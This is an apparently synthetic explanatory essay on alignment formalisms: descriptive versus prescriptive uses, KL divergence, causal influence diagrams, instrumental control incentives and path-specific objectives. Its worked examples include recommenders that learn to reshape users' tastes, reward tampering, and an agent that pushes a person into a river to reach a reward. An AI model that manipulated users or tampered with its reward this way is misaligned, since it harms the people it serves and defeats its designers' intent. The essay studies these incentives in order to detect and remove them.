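# Alignment formalisms used both to describe AI systems and to design them

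## Two uses of a formalism and how to tell them apart

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of its theory relies on a few mathematical tools, including diagrams of cause and effect, measures of the gap between two probability distributions, and formulas for how much an action changes the world. Each is a formalism, a mathematical object with its definitions and theorems, considered separately from any claim about what it applies to.

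Researchers use formalisms descriptively, to represent how a system behaves, and prescriptively, to specify how engineers should build a system or how it should act. When the formalism and the system don't match, the mismatch counts against the formalism if the use is descriptive and against the system if it is prescriptive. Some formalisms have served both purposes. A causal diagram can show what an existing agent has reason to influence, and an engineer can use the same diagram to define a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. Quantilizers, agents that sample from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions, began as a proposal for a safe design, and theorists now use them to explain how ordinary training behaves. Impact measures, which score how much an action changes the world, have served both as training penalties and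 as descriptions of what agents tend to do.

Using the same formalism to describe AI systems and to design them can lead writers to confuse the two uses. They may cite a theorem about a design that nobody has built as a finding about deployed chatbots, or treat a regularity in deployed chatbots as a guarantee. Either inference can be legitimate, but it needs extra premises, which are hard to spot until it is clear whether the formalism is being used to describe or to design.

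### Agents, rewards and graphs

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever those actions affect. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates the usual picture with Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels, and playing well means finding the input with the best output. This is written as arg max f(a), the action a that scores highest when f gives each action a score. The survey contrasts Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, is smaller than it, and has no such function to work with. Most of the mathematics assumes an agent in Alexei's position, although real systems are in Emmy's.

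A policy is the rule, usually a probabilistic one, by which an agent chooses. If a video site's recommender shows one clip per visit, chosen from three kinds, its policy is a set of three probabilities, one for each kind. Suppose the site's owners want satisfied viewers but can only measure minutes watched. Minutes watched is then the proxy reward, the score they use to train or select the system, which may differ from what they want. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward, which does not make it desirable. If clips made to provoke outrage keep people watching longest, the optimal policy for minutes watched shows only those clips.

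| | Minutes watched | Base distribution | Mildly trained policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cooking | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outrage | 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Expected minutes | | 2.8 | 3.5 | 6 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.15 | 2.30 |

The base distribution is the trusted or initial distribution over actions. Designers try to keep an optimized policy close to it. Here it is the mix of clips that the site's editors used to show. For a language model, it would usually be the model's distribution over replies before a given round of training.

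KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a policy π has departed from a base distribution b. For each action, take the density ratio π(a)/b(a), which is how many times more likely the action has become. Take its natural logarithm, then average the logarithms using the new policy's probabilities as weights:

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / b(a) )

For the mildly trained policy, the three terms are −0.089 for news, −0.086 for cooking and 0.330 for outrage, which sum to about 0.154 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The optimal policy assigns all its probability to a clip that the editors showed one time in ten, so its divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

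KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. From the optimal policy to the editors' mix, it is infinite, because the editors showed clips that the optimal policy never shows. KL divergence is also an average, so it can be small even when the probability of a rare action changes greatly. If that action would be disastrous, the density ratio matters more. For example, if training raises an action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and spreads the loss evenly over all other actions, the density ratio for that action is 1,000, while the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats.

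A causal graph is a drawing in which each node is a variable and each arrow is a direct influence. In the graph rain → wet pavement → falls, the absence of an arrow directly from rain to falls represents the claim that rain makes people fall only by wetting the pavement, so drying the pavement would prevent the falls even while it rained. In a causal influence diagram, the version that alignment researchers use most, each node is also marked as a decision, a utility (what the agent's choices aim to maximize) or a chance event.

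### How alignment researchers have drawn the contrast

The plainest statement of the divide is in MacDermott's *Normative vs descriptive models of agency* (2023), which sorts research on the foundations of agency into two branches. The normative branch is about how to build an ideal agent in principle. *Embedded Agency* is a typical example, and MacDermott calls the branch "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. As Demski and Garrabrant explain it, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, and it stands outside the world it acts on. The hunt is for an equally clear theory of agents that are part of the world they act on.

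The descriptive branch studies agents that already exist. According to MacDermott, its most ambitious aim is to start from a description that doesn't mention agency, such as a neural network's weights or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and work out what goals and picture of the world the system has, if any. This would let researchers check whether an AI system is aligned, and perhaps edit its goals. A more modest aim is to understand goals well enough to steer how they form during training. Researchers in the normative branch once hoped to build an aligned system by hand from first principles. MacDermott thinks this hope has faded because ordinary machine learning has progressed too quickly.

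MacDermott also lists the subproblems on each side, and nearly all of them have a counterpart on the other. For example, the normative question of how an agent should reason about its own possible actions corresponds to the descriptive question of how to identify actions in a physical system. The only descriptive problem without a counterpart is identifying which parts of the world are agents. MacDermott ends the post by asking readers whether the whole division is misguided.

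The distinction may not sort research cleanly, because some formalisms fit on both sides. Logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computing time, is on MacDermott's normative list. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (Wentworth, 2019) had also classed it as normative, because bacteria and cats probably have no such thing inside them. In the discussion under *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth still held that the algorithm didn't describe bacteria, but thought the criterion that defines a good logical inductor probably would apply to *E. coli*, which puts that part of the formalism on the descriptive side. Wentworth didn't expect the criterion to reveal much about *E. coli* that older theorems hadn't.

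*The Plan* gives a cleaner example of one problem approached in two ways. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant worked, had studied "tiling" agents, which make copies of themselves. They had in mind an AI that rewrites itself and must keep its guarantees, so they modeled the problem as a proof system proving things about its successor. Wentworth saw the same problem as a baseline model of evolution, which could start with agents that copy themselves exactly, then add small copying errors, and then move to a population one could compare with real organisms. Proof systems would be an unnatural starting point for studying evolution, and a model of mutation doesn't give an engineer any guarantees.

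Garrabrant, replying in the comments, doubted that the contrast was very deep and suggested that one way to define agency is as the pipeline from the prescriptive to the descriptive. On a natural reading, this means that an agent is something whose behavior results from some standard of what would be good to do. Any description of an agent then has to include that standard, so descriptive and prescriptive theories of agents can't be separated.

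Wentworth replied that a researcher who starts from prescriptive principles will systematically miss things, and gave three reasons. First, evolution and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, tend to find broad optima, where many neighboring designs do about as well. Wentworth expects this to explain why organisms and trained networks are often modular. No prescriptive principle would predict it, because a narrow optimum is still an optimum. Second, starting from prescriptive principles makes it easy to skip questions whose answers they presuppose, such as what a goal is or what counts as an optimizer. Third, Wentworth cited the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, drawing on an earlier disagreement with Demski.

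The Kelly rule tells a gambler to stake the fraction of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. With a coin that wins 60% of the time and pays even money, that fraction is a fifth. A gambler who cares only about expected money should instead stake everything on every toss, since each toss multiplies expected wealth by 1.2. After 100 tosses, that gambler's expected wealth is about 80 million times the starting sum, but the chance of having anything left is less than one in a sextillion. A gambler following the Kelly rule typically ends with about seven and a half times the starting sum.

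In 2021, Demski defended the orthodox view in long comments on a post called *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility*. Demski argued that if someone's utility really is linear in money, the all-in strategy is correct even when bets repeat. On this view, Kelly betting makes sense for people whose utility is roughly logarithmic, and other defenses of the rule tacitly replace average outcomes with typical ones. Demski (2021) later made the full case in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. But Demski also conceded that the all-in gambler looks insane, and asked whether natural selection would ever produce such agents.

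Wentworth answered that this question conflated two others. The first is whether maximizing expected utility implies good performance, which matters to someone looking for advice. The second is whether good performance implies maximizing expected utility, which matters to someone predicting what selection will produce. The answer to the second can be yes even though many utility maximizers go broke. Because the two implications are converses, proving one doesn't settle the other.

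Demski accepted the correction and agreed that the descriptive lens was the better one here, but didn't think it changed much. In Demski's summary, the corrected position was that agents maximize expected utility and that evolution under Kelly-like conditions will make their utility close to logarithmic. This looked piecemeal to Demski, because it starts from a firm principle about averages and then picks the utility function by a separate argument about medians or typical outcomes. Demski wanted a theory that merged the two, as logical induction had merged probability theory with a theory of which prior beliefs to start from, and expected anyone who took the descriptive route to eventually want one too.

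Wentworth has the stronger argument on method, because it is good practice to keep an implication separate from its converse. The broader claim, that a prescriptive start misses things and a descriptive start doesn't, has less support. Wentworth reports not having seen any key principle that a descriptive start would miss, which is some evidence, but it comes from one researcher's experience. The Kelly example doesn't settle the question either, because predicting that selection produces Kelly bettors first requires an account of what Kelly betting is good for, and Demski's complaint was about the state of that account.

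### The shopping list

Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, an idea that goes back to a passage in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in the basket. At the end, the two lists may match word for word. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article on *Intention*, explains that if a list and the basket disagree, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Since the lists can be identical, telling which is which requires knowing how each person is using theirs.

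The test is harder to apply in some cases. A shopper who finds that the store has no butter may cross it off the list, but this is a change of plan, whereas the detective who crosses it off is admitting a mistake. Engineers, like the shopper, change their plan when they drop a specification as too expensive. Predictions are also harder to classify, because the world has not turned out as written either when a forecast fails or when an order goes unfilled. The difference is whether someone had undertaken to make it turn out that way.

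Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of theory, where alignment researchers mostly distinguish two. David Bell, Howard Raiffa and Amos Tversky set out the scheme in *Decision Making* (1988). Descriptive theories describe how people decide, and are tested against observed choices. Normative theories specify how an ideally rational being would decide, and are judged by whether the idealization is acceptable on reflection. Prescriptive theories are meant to help actual people, with their limited time and attention, decide better, and they succeed if they help. A psychologist who records how gamblers size their bets is doing descriptive work. Deriving the Kelly fraction from logarithmic utility is normative work. An adviser who tells clients to stake half the Kelly fraction, knowing that they overrate their own luck, is doing prescriptive work, and the advice may be good even though an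 ideal gambler would ignore it.

Alignment writers use "normative" and "prescriptive" loosely. MacDermott's "normative" and Wentworth's "prescriptive" cover much the same research, most of which is normative in the 1988 sense because it concerns ideal agents, not what to build now. Its use becomes prescriptive when someone proposes a real system modeled on the ideal. Such a system only approximates the ideal, so a theorem about the ideal may not hold for it.

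Normative and descriptive theories may not be fully separable. In *Neurath's ship*, a commentary on the psychology of reasoning, Waldmann (2011) holds that normative theories of rationality are themselves idealized descriptions of rational agents, so the relation between the two is constitutive. This view is close to Garrabrant's pipeline. But Waldmann also warns against letting descriptive theory collapse into any one normative theory, and defends a partial separation. That is enough for practical purposes, because a reader can still ask what a particular claim commits its author to, even if agency in general turns out to involve norms and facts together.

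### Four questions for any claim

The distinction is useful when one applies it to individual claims rather than to whole research programs. When someone uses a formalism to make a claim about AI systems, one can usually tell which use it is, and what would make the claim true, by asking four questions.

1. *When model and system disagree, which one do people correct?* This is the shopping-list test. It works best with a definite disagreement in mind. "The policy stays close to its base distribution" may be a report on a trained model or a requirement for one. Imagine a measurement of 40 nats and ask who has to go back to work, the theorist or the training team.

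2. *Does the theorem cover every system of a kind, or one that somebody means to build?* Wentworth's 2019 post makes this the central difference. A designer looks for existence proofs: given some desirable properties, find one system that has them. Someone describing agents needs a characterization: given some realistic properties, show that anything which has them must also have some further feature. The trade-offs run opposite ways. The designer wants the strongest properties available and doesn't mind if most agents lack them, while the describer will settle for weak properties so long as real agents have them. It is tempting to rank the two and say that whoever understands all agents understands the one under construction. MacDermott resisted that in the comments, on the ground that building a perfect chess program is simply a different task from summarizing how an arbitrary program plays,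 which one could attempt without knowing the rules.

3. *Are the assumptions facts to check, or conditions to bring about?* Suppose that a safety theorem assumes a base distribution which rarely produces catastrophic actions. Someone applying the theorem to a model that already exists has to go and sample from that model's base distribution. Someone designing a new model can curate the data until the assumption holds. It is best to ask this of each assumption separately, because most real claims contain some of both.

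4. *What evidence would refute the claim?* If no behavior of any system would count, the sentence is a piece of mathematics or a statement of policy, and its author may have done nothing to connect it with actual systems. If some behavior would count, it helps to say beforehand which. There is a limit to what such evidence can settle. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, argues that for almost every theory on which real agents are approximately rational there is a rival, impossible to tell apart by observation, that divides the agent into parts quite differently. The ideal theory doesn't care how an agent is put together inside, and the psychologist cares about little else. So a good match between a formalism and a system's behavior is weak support for any claim that the formalism's parts (its beliefs, say, or its utilities) are there inside the system.

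The answers tend to go together. When a claim is plainly descriptive, a mismatch with the system is a reason to revise the model, the theorem covers a class of systems, the assumptions need checking, and some observation would refute the claim. When the answers are mixed, the author has often borrowed a result from the other use.

### One graph, two claims

The earlier video site example can be drawn as a causal influence diagram with four nodes. Viewing history is a chance node. Tonight's recommendation is the decision node, and it depends on the history. Minutes watched tonight is the utility node, and the viewer's taste next month is a second chance node. Both have arrows from the history and the recommendation. No arrow leaves the taste node, so although tonight's recommendation may well change what the viewer likes, that change can't affect the utility in this diagram.

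In any system that fits the graph, a policy can't score higher by influencing next month's taste, because that taste doesn't affect the quantity the policy maximizes. The graph therefore contains no instrumental control incentive on taste. Such an incentive exists when an optimal agent could obtain a different utility through its influence on the variable.

The graph can be used in two ways. An auditor examining the site's current recommender might write, "This system has no incentive to change its users' tastes." A design team planning a replacement might write, "The new system shall have no incentive to change its users' tastes." Both would attach the same graph and cite the same argument.

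Suppose it then emerges that the site tests several versions of its recommender each month and keeps whichever one has raised total watch time over the month. That selection is a form of training, and it rewards a version for changing viewers' tastes in ways that raise watch time. Take a viewer who currently prefers cooking, and count only two visits, one tonight and one next month. A cooking clip holds this viewer for 3 minutes on each visit, 6 in total. An outrage clip holds them for only 2 minutes tonight but gives them a taste for outrage, so the next one holds them for 6 minutes and the total is 8. Cooking is the better choice for tonight's minutes, but outrage produces the higher total because it changes the viewer's taste. The auditor has to correct the graph, by adding an arrow from taste to a utility that now includes next month's minutes, and withdraw the sentence. If the new system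 turns out to be selected in the same way, the design team leaves its graph unchanged and ends the monthly selection.

The argument covers every system that fits the graph, however the arrows work in detail. This generality helps the auditor, who can't observe what viewers are thinking and may not know the exact function from clips to minutes. The auditor then only has to show that the system fits the graph, though that is most of the work. The generality helps the design team less, because the argument doesn't show that anyone can build such a system or that it would recommend anything worth watching. To show that, the team needs an existence result or a prototype.

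The argument relies on at least three assumptions: that the utility stops at the end of the evening, that the drawing leaves out no relevant arrow, and that the trained policy is near enough to optimal for a result about optimal policies to apply. The auditor checks the utility by reading the training code and then, since the monthly contest won't appear in the code, by asking how the company decides which version to ship. The design team can decide to make this assumption true, but it can't decide whether the drawing leaves out an arrow. If one clip can change a viewer's taste within the same evening, then taste affects that night's minutes regardless of the specification, so the team, like the auditor, has to find out whether this happens. Near-optimality is partly under the team's control, since the team can train for longer but can't guarantee that the training will succeed.

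The auditor's sentence could be tested with two training runs in simulation, one with viewers whose tastes can change and one with viewers whose tastes are fixed, but otherwise alike. If the auditor is right, both runs should settle on equally good policies for tonight's minutes, with no systematic lean toward clips that reshape taste. With the monthly contest in place, the policies would differ, favoring cooking for the viewers with fixed tastes and outrage for the others. These runs would be better evidence than a finding that users' tastes have drifted toward outrage, which wouldn't refute the auditor. The graph has an arrow from recommendation to taste, so drift might be a side effect of a system that gains nothing by it.

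The design team's sentence is a requirement, so a system that fails the test violates it rather than refuting it. Evidence can, however, refute the beliefs that led the team to adopt the requirement: that a recommender of this kind is feasible, that it will earn enough to keep the site open, and that removing the incentive will protect the viewers. The last belief is the shakiest, because a system with no incentive to change people's tastes also has no incentive to avoid changing them.

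## Turning a causal diagram into a training objective

Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. An analyst would draw what someone could choose, what they could find out beforehand and what they hoped to gain, then work out the best choice from the drawing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do after training on a given objective. The diagrams can also guide the system's designer, who changes the objective until the graph no longer contains an unwanted incentive.

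As early as 2019, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues) proposed using its method both to identify algorithms with problematic incentives and to design algorithms with better ones. But a diagram without the bad incentive doesn't specify how to train a system that fits it. Deriving a training method required a further construction, which relies on several things that aren't needed to diagnose the incentive.

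### Reading an incentive off a graph

In a causal influence diagram, the arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe before choosing. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. In one of the 2019 examples, a system recommends how many calories a user should eat, and the utility is the user's fitness. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker, but the system observes only the step count.

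The graph doesn't show how strong each influence is, or whether it raises or lowers the variable it points to. A structural causal influence model adds this information by giving every node except the decision a function that computes the node's value from its parents' values and a random term. With these functions, one can ask what would have happened to one variable under a different decision while the rest of the system responded to the actual one. The definition of an incentive depends on such questions.

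In 2019, Everitt and colleagues had used a simpler definition, in which an agent had an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it would get more utility if it could set that variable at will. By this standard, the calorie system has an incentive on physical activity, even though its food advice doesn't affect how much anyone walks in the graph. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a chess program would always have such an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. Because the definition overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behavior, they replaced it with one that also requires the agent to be able to affect the variable.

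The 2021 version is the instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on a variable X, given its observations o, if for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d for which

E[ U(X_d) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

Here U is total utility and X_d is the value that X would have had under d. U(X_d) is the utility when X takes that value but everything else follows from the agent's actual decision.

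In the video site's monthly contest, showing outrage clips on both visits is optimal for the viewer who starts out preferring cooking. It yields 8 minutes of viewing (2 tonight and 6 next month), compared with 6 for cooking. The test for an incentive on taste keeps both outrage clips but gives the viewer the taste that a cooking clip would have left. The second outrage clip then holds them for only 2 minutes, and the total falls from 8 to 4. Because the total changes, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on taste.

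The graphical test uses only the structure of the diagram. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. If no such path exists, either the decision can't affect X, so X_d is the same as X, or X can't affect the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, whatever the functions are.

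To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues take any graph with such a path and construct a system that has the incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the one before it, and the utility equals the value that reaches the end. The optimal decision gives a utility of 1, but the utility drops to 0 if X takes the value it would have had under the other decision. A path therefore shows only that some system with this graph has the incentive, so an auditor who finds one still has to check whether the system under review has the incentive and how strong it is.

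The test is also relevant to intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines what it means for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally, and proves that an agent can do so only if the outcome lies on a path from the decision to a utility.

If an incentive depends on a path in the diagram, an obvious fix is to delete that path. *Agent Incentives* does this for a recommender whose designers want clicks but don't want the system to shift users' opinions to get them. The redesigned system is rewarded for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, but finding posts the user would originally have clicked still increases it.

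### From the graph to an objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) developed this repair into a general procedure for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that observes a state, acts and receives a reward at each time step.

The designers first divide the state into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily have bad results. A person's political beliefs are delicate, for example, because there may be no defensible ranking of beliefs to reward, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. In other cases the designers have a ranking but can't use it. If Z is the physical implementation of the reward function, an agent that tampers with it may also disable the penalty for tampering, and if Z is the market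 price of an asset, rewarding influence over it may be illegal. Leaving Z out of the reward formula isn't enough to remove the incentive to influence it, because the agent can still increase its reward by changing Z whenever Z affects S.

Next, the designer copies the graph and deletes the arrows through which the agent's present and future actions could reach Z. These include the arrows from S to Z, since an action could otherwise affect Z through S. The arrows out of Z stay. In a recommender, users' tastes therefore still determine which clips do well, so the agent has to respond to the tastes it finds.

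The cut removes some of Z's causes, so the designer has to supply its values another way. The designer chooses a default action ā and works out Z_ā, the "natural" values that the delicate variables would take if the agent did ā. The designer also assumes some policy π for the agent's later actions, which reduces a series of decisions to a single one that the graphical test can handle.

Training then maximizes the effect that remains. The score of an action a is

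score(a) = U(a, π, Z_ā) − U(ā, π)

The first term is the total reward when the agent does a now and follows π afterwards, with the delicate variables at their natural values. The second is the total reward under the default. It is the same for every a, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is best.

Suppose the default on the video site is cooking clips. Under the objective, outrage clips then score 2 + 2 = 4 minutes and cooking clips score 6, so cooking now wins. The engineer is training on the same 4 that the analyst compared with 8 when diagnosing whether influence over taste matters to the utility. Using the 4 in place of the 8 stops that influence from mattering.

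The edited graph accurately describes the objective but not the world, where clips still change tastes. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent's incentives depend on the model in which its policy is optimal. For an agent trained to optimality on this score, the edited graph is that model. It has no path from the action to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z, even though the path exists in the world.

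The natural values can come from any of three baselines.

| Baseline | Values given to the delicate state | What the designer has to know | In the recommender experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A forecast from the current state under a trusted policy | How the whole system would evolve under that policy | Preferences after uniformly random recommendations |
| State | A direct rule for how the delicate state changes | How the delicate state tends to evolve | Each user's favorite topic gains slightly at each step |
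| Fixed | The current or initial value, held constant | The recorded value, and that it would change little | Preferences held where they started |

Farquhar and colleagues regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as heuristics for designers who can't simulate the full system. All three need imputed values that don't depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. If the values depend on what the agent does, the objective reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning and the incentive returns.

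Several earlier proposals fit this scheme. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020 to counter reward tampering, rewards the agent for a different action from the one it took. This amounts to a policy baseline that uses a separate sample from the agent's own policy. Counterfactual reward functions, which depend on what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, also use a policy baseline. The recommender with a separately trained preference model uses a fixed baseline.

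The oldest proposal that Farquhar and colleagues list is Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which credits the idea to Chris Olah. An action A, drawn from a distribution d, determines what happens in the channel B. A second action A′, drawn from d′, then determines the outcome, with B held at the value that A produced. The distribution d is optimal if no d′ does better against it, so the agent's own distribution serves as the default. A reader of Taylor's post gave an example in which an agent outputs 0 or 1, an antagonist copies the output, and the agent earns 1 only if the two differ. The agent never earns anything, yet tossing a fair coin is optimal under Taylor's objective and scores 0.5, so a good score on a path-specific objective does not predict real reward.

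### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment is small enough to check by hand. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path is slow and earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and trying to take it has no effect while they are there. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns 0 and clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state.

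An "oracle" return used to judge the results subtracts 11 for barging. It represents what the designers care about, and the agent never trains on it.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward in the edited model | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | n/a | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | Adapts after accidents | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

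The path-specific agent in this experiment uses a fixed baseline. While the person is on the path, its objective evaluates every plan as if they will stay there. This gives the short route no value, so the agent goes around. It scores only a tenth as much as the standard agent on the ordinary measure, which doesn't take the person into account.

At each step, the agent in the bottom row has a 10% chance of acting at random, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. The next evaluation starts from the person's new position, and the agent then takes the short way. Since each push is worth 11 points, the gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that this happens in about one run in twenty. Farquhar and colleagues consider this adaptation a strength because an agent that kept to the long way after an accident would have a lower oracle return.

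In this example, the objective discourages the agent from barging only because barging wastes a step. If delay did not reduce the payoff, barging and then taking the long way would also be worth 1 in the edited model, where the person never moves. The payoffs include no reward for pulling the person out of the water. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could simply penalize barging in this toy problem. They intend the method for delicate states where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

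### A recommender that changes its users

The second experiment uses a simulated recommender from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks choose articles and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. The networks learn by gradient descent, but every ten steps the training procedure also replaces the worst of them with copies of the best. This replacement resembles the monthly selection on the video site, and it favors networks that have made their users more predictable.

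Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust because they thought a site may try to earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to steer preferences. They then computed the contest score once for each baseline, with preferences set to their natural values.

Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, loyalties changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves the networks to different users at every step, looked effective early on because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted more.

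Preferences drifted under all of these methods, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Drift is unavoidable in the simulation because users come to like whatever they see. Their preferences also change faster when they see the same topic repeatedly, and an accurate recommender repeats topics. A network with no incentive to shape preferences will therefore still shape them by making accurate recommendations.

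The experiment is good evidence that the objective removes a pressure that the contest creates. It is weaker evidence about real recommenders, because the simulation uses an assumed rule for how preferences change, and the designers had full access to preferences that a real site would have to infer. This experiment had no oracle return either. Farquhar and colleagues explain that they don't know what desirable behavior for user preferences would be, which is why they classed preferences as delicate.

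### What the design needs and the diagnosis did not

The test for an incentive depends on a quantity nobody can observe, which is how many minutes someone would watch if they had seen outrage clips but had the taste of someone who saw cooking clips. The auditor never has to compute this quantity, because the graph alone can show that no incentive exists, but the engineer has to estimate it at every training step.

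Experiments generally can't supply that number once effects extend beyond a single time step. The difficulty comes from variables that carry an action's effect to the reward along both a path the designer kept and one the designer cut. In the recommender, loyalty affects clicks directly and also through preferences, because frequent visitors see more articles and their preferences change more. The objective requires the loyalty that the chosen article produces for the direct path and the loyalty that the default article would have produced for the path through preferences, but no real user can have both. In a simulation, the designer can compute both histories with the same random draws and combine them. Outside a simulation, the designer needs extra assumptions. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) cites work by Carroll and colleagues that, under one set of such assumptions,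 uses gradual shifts in users' behavior to infer what they would have clicked.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, all three baselines remove the incentive even where they estimate the natural values badly, because the imputed values don't respond to the action. This holds if the rest of the calculation is right, and *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how that calculation can go wrong. In its example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players to sell them expensive weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy mace comes to overrate maces and buys one. The designers declare the player's ranking of weapons delicate, and tell the system to predict purchases as though the ranking had not changed.

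The same match also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. In all of the system's data, players who learned to use maces also came to overrate them, so it's impossible to tell from the data which change led to the purchase. If the system's predictive model attributes purchases to skill, then holding the ranking fixed changes nothing, and the system keeps matching newcomers with mace-wielders. The graph passes the path test, but the forbidden influence still affects the learned model's predictions through skill, which the designers didn't hold fixed.

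A commenter on their post replied that the designers could treat knowledge of the game as delicate too. Each addition closes one route but also removes something the agent could use to do its job, and the commenter noted that continuing this way would eventually leave the agent choosing opponents at random. Deciding what counts as delicate or robust therefore requires knowing how the variables interact and making what Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

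The outcome also depends on what the designer counts as the agent. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole learning system and its utility is the reward, the next state of the world lies on a path to the utility, and the graph admits an incentive to control it. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, its utility is that estimate, and its effect on the next state is a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical machine. Carey warns that in the second case the machine's influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the objective, so an engineer can't make a system safer just by redrawing the diagram without the path.

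The default also matters. In one example from the discussion of Taylor's proposal, a poor choice makes the agent ignore useful evidence. A coin decides whether someone will press a button. Paperclips are valuable if they press it and staples if they don't, and the agent sees the coin before choosing which to make, so it should follow the coin. But Taylor's objective draws the button press from its overall probability, whatever the coin shows, so if paperclips are worth slightly more, the agent always makes paperclips. A policy baseline can avoid this because it forecasts the delicate state from the current state, which can include the coin. A fixed baseline would still miss the coin's evidence because the button has not yet moved.

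Performance can suffer even when everything else works. In an example from the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, a site suggests five posts in a row, and a user who declines one leaves. Users click on a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on the rest. Five panda posts therefore average 2 clicks, and five cat posts average about 0.97. With opinions held fixed, the agent values the panda posts at only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats and gets about half as many clicks as it could. That is the intended result, but a company that earns money from clicks may not choose it.

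Carey found only a handful of practical experiments that had built on these incentive concepts by 2024, and suggested that this was partly because the necessary knowledge is hard to obtain. Building a path-specific objective for a recommender requires either the agent's own causal model of how it changes users' preferences or an account of how those preferences evolve naturally. Most leading systems did not use explicit causal models, and user data is expensive. MONA, a later method for training language agents, avoids some of these requirements by restricting what the agent's training reward can depend on.

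### Removing an incentive and removing an influence

A path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives rough handling. They draw a parallel with computer security, where making users type a repository's name before deleting it protects against accidents but does nothing against an attacker. Their method suits systems where accidents are unlikely to do harm but deliberate action easily could.

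The graph can show when side effects are possible. Carey defines an impact incentive, which is present when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. The graphical condition is that the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision, whether or not there is a path between them. The video site's original graph, whose utility counted only the minutes watched tonight, meets this condition for next month's taste, even though the path test rules out a control incentive there. If the clip that holds a viewer longest tonight also radicalizes them, the agent will show it even though its utility doesn't depend on their politics.

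Armstrong and Gorman raised this point against the earlier term "control incentive". In the comments, the researchers who had introduced the term agreed that an agent without such an incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect, and said they had added the word "instrumental" to make the distinction clear. Armstrong and Gorman's side replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, because when the delicate variable shares information with others that the agent does use, the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the delicate variable on purpose. Renaming the incentive doesn't address that case, which Farquhar and colleagues later listed as an open problem for their own method. Designers who know what value the variable should keep can instead use impact penalties, which discourage the influence itself.

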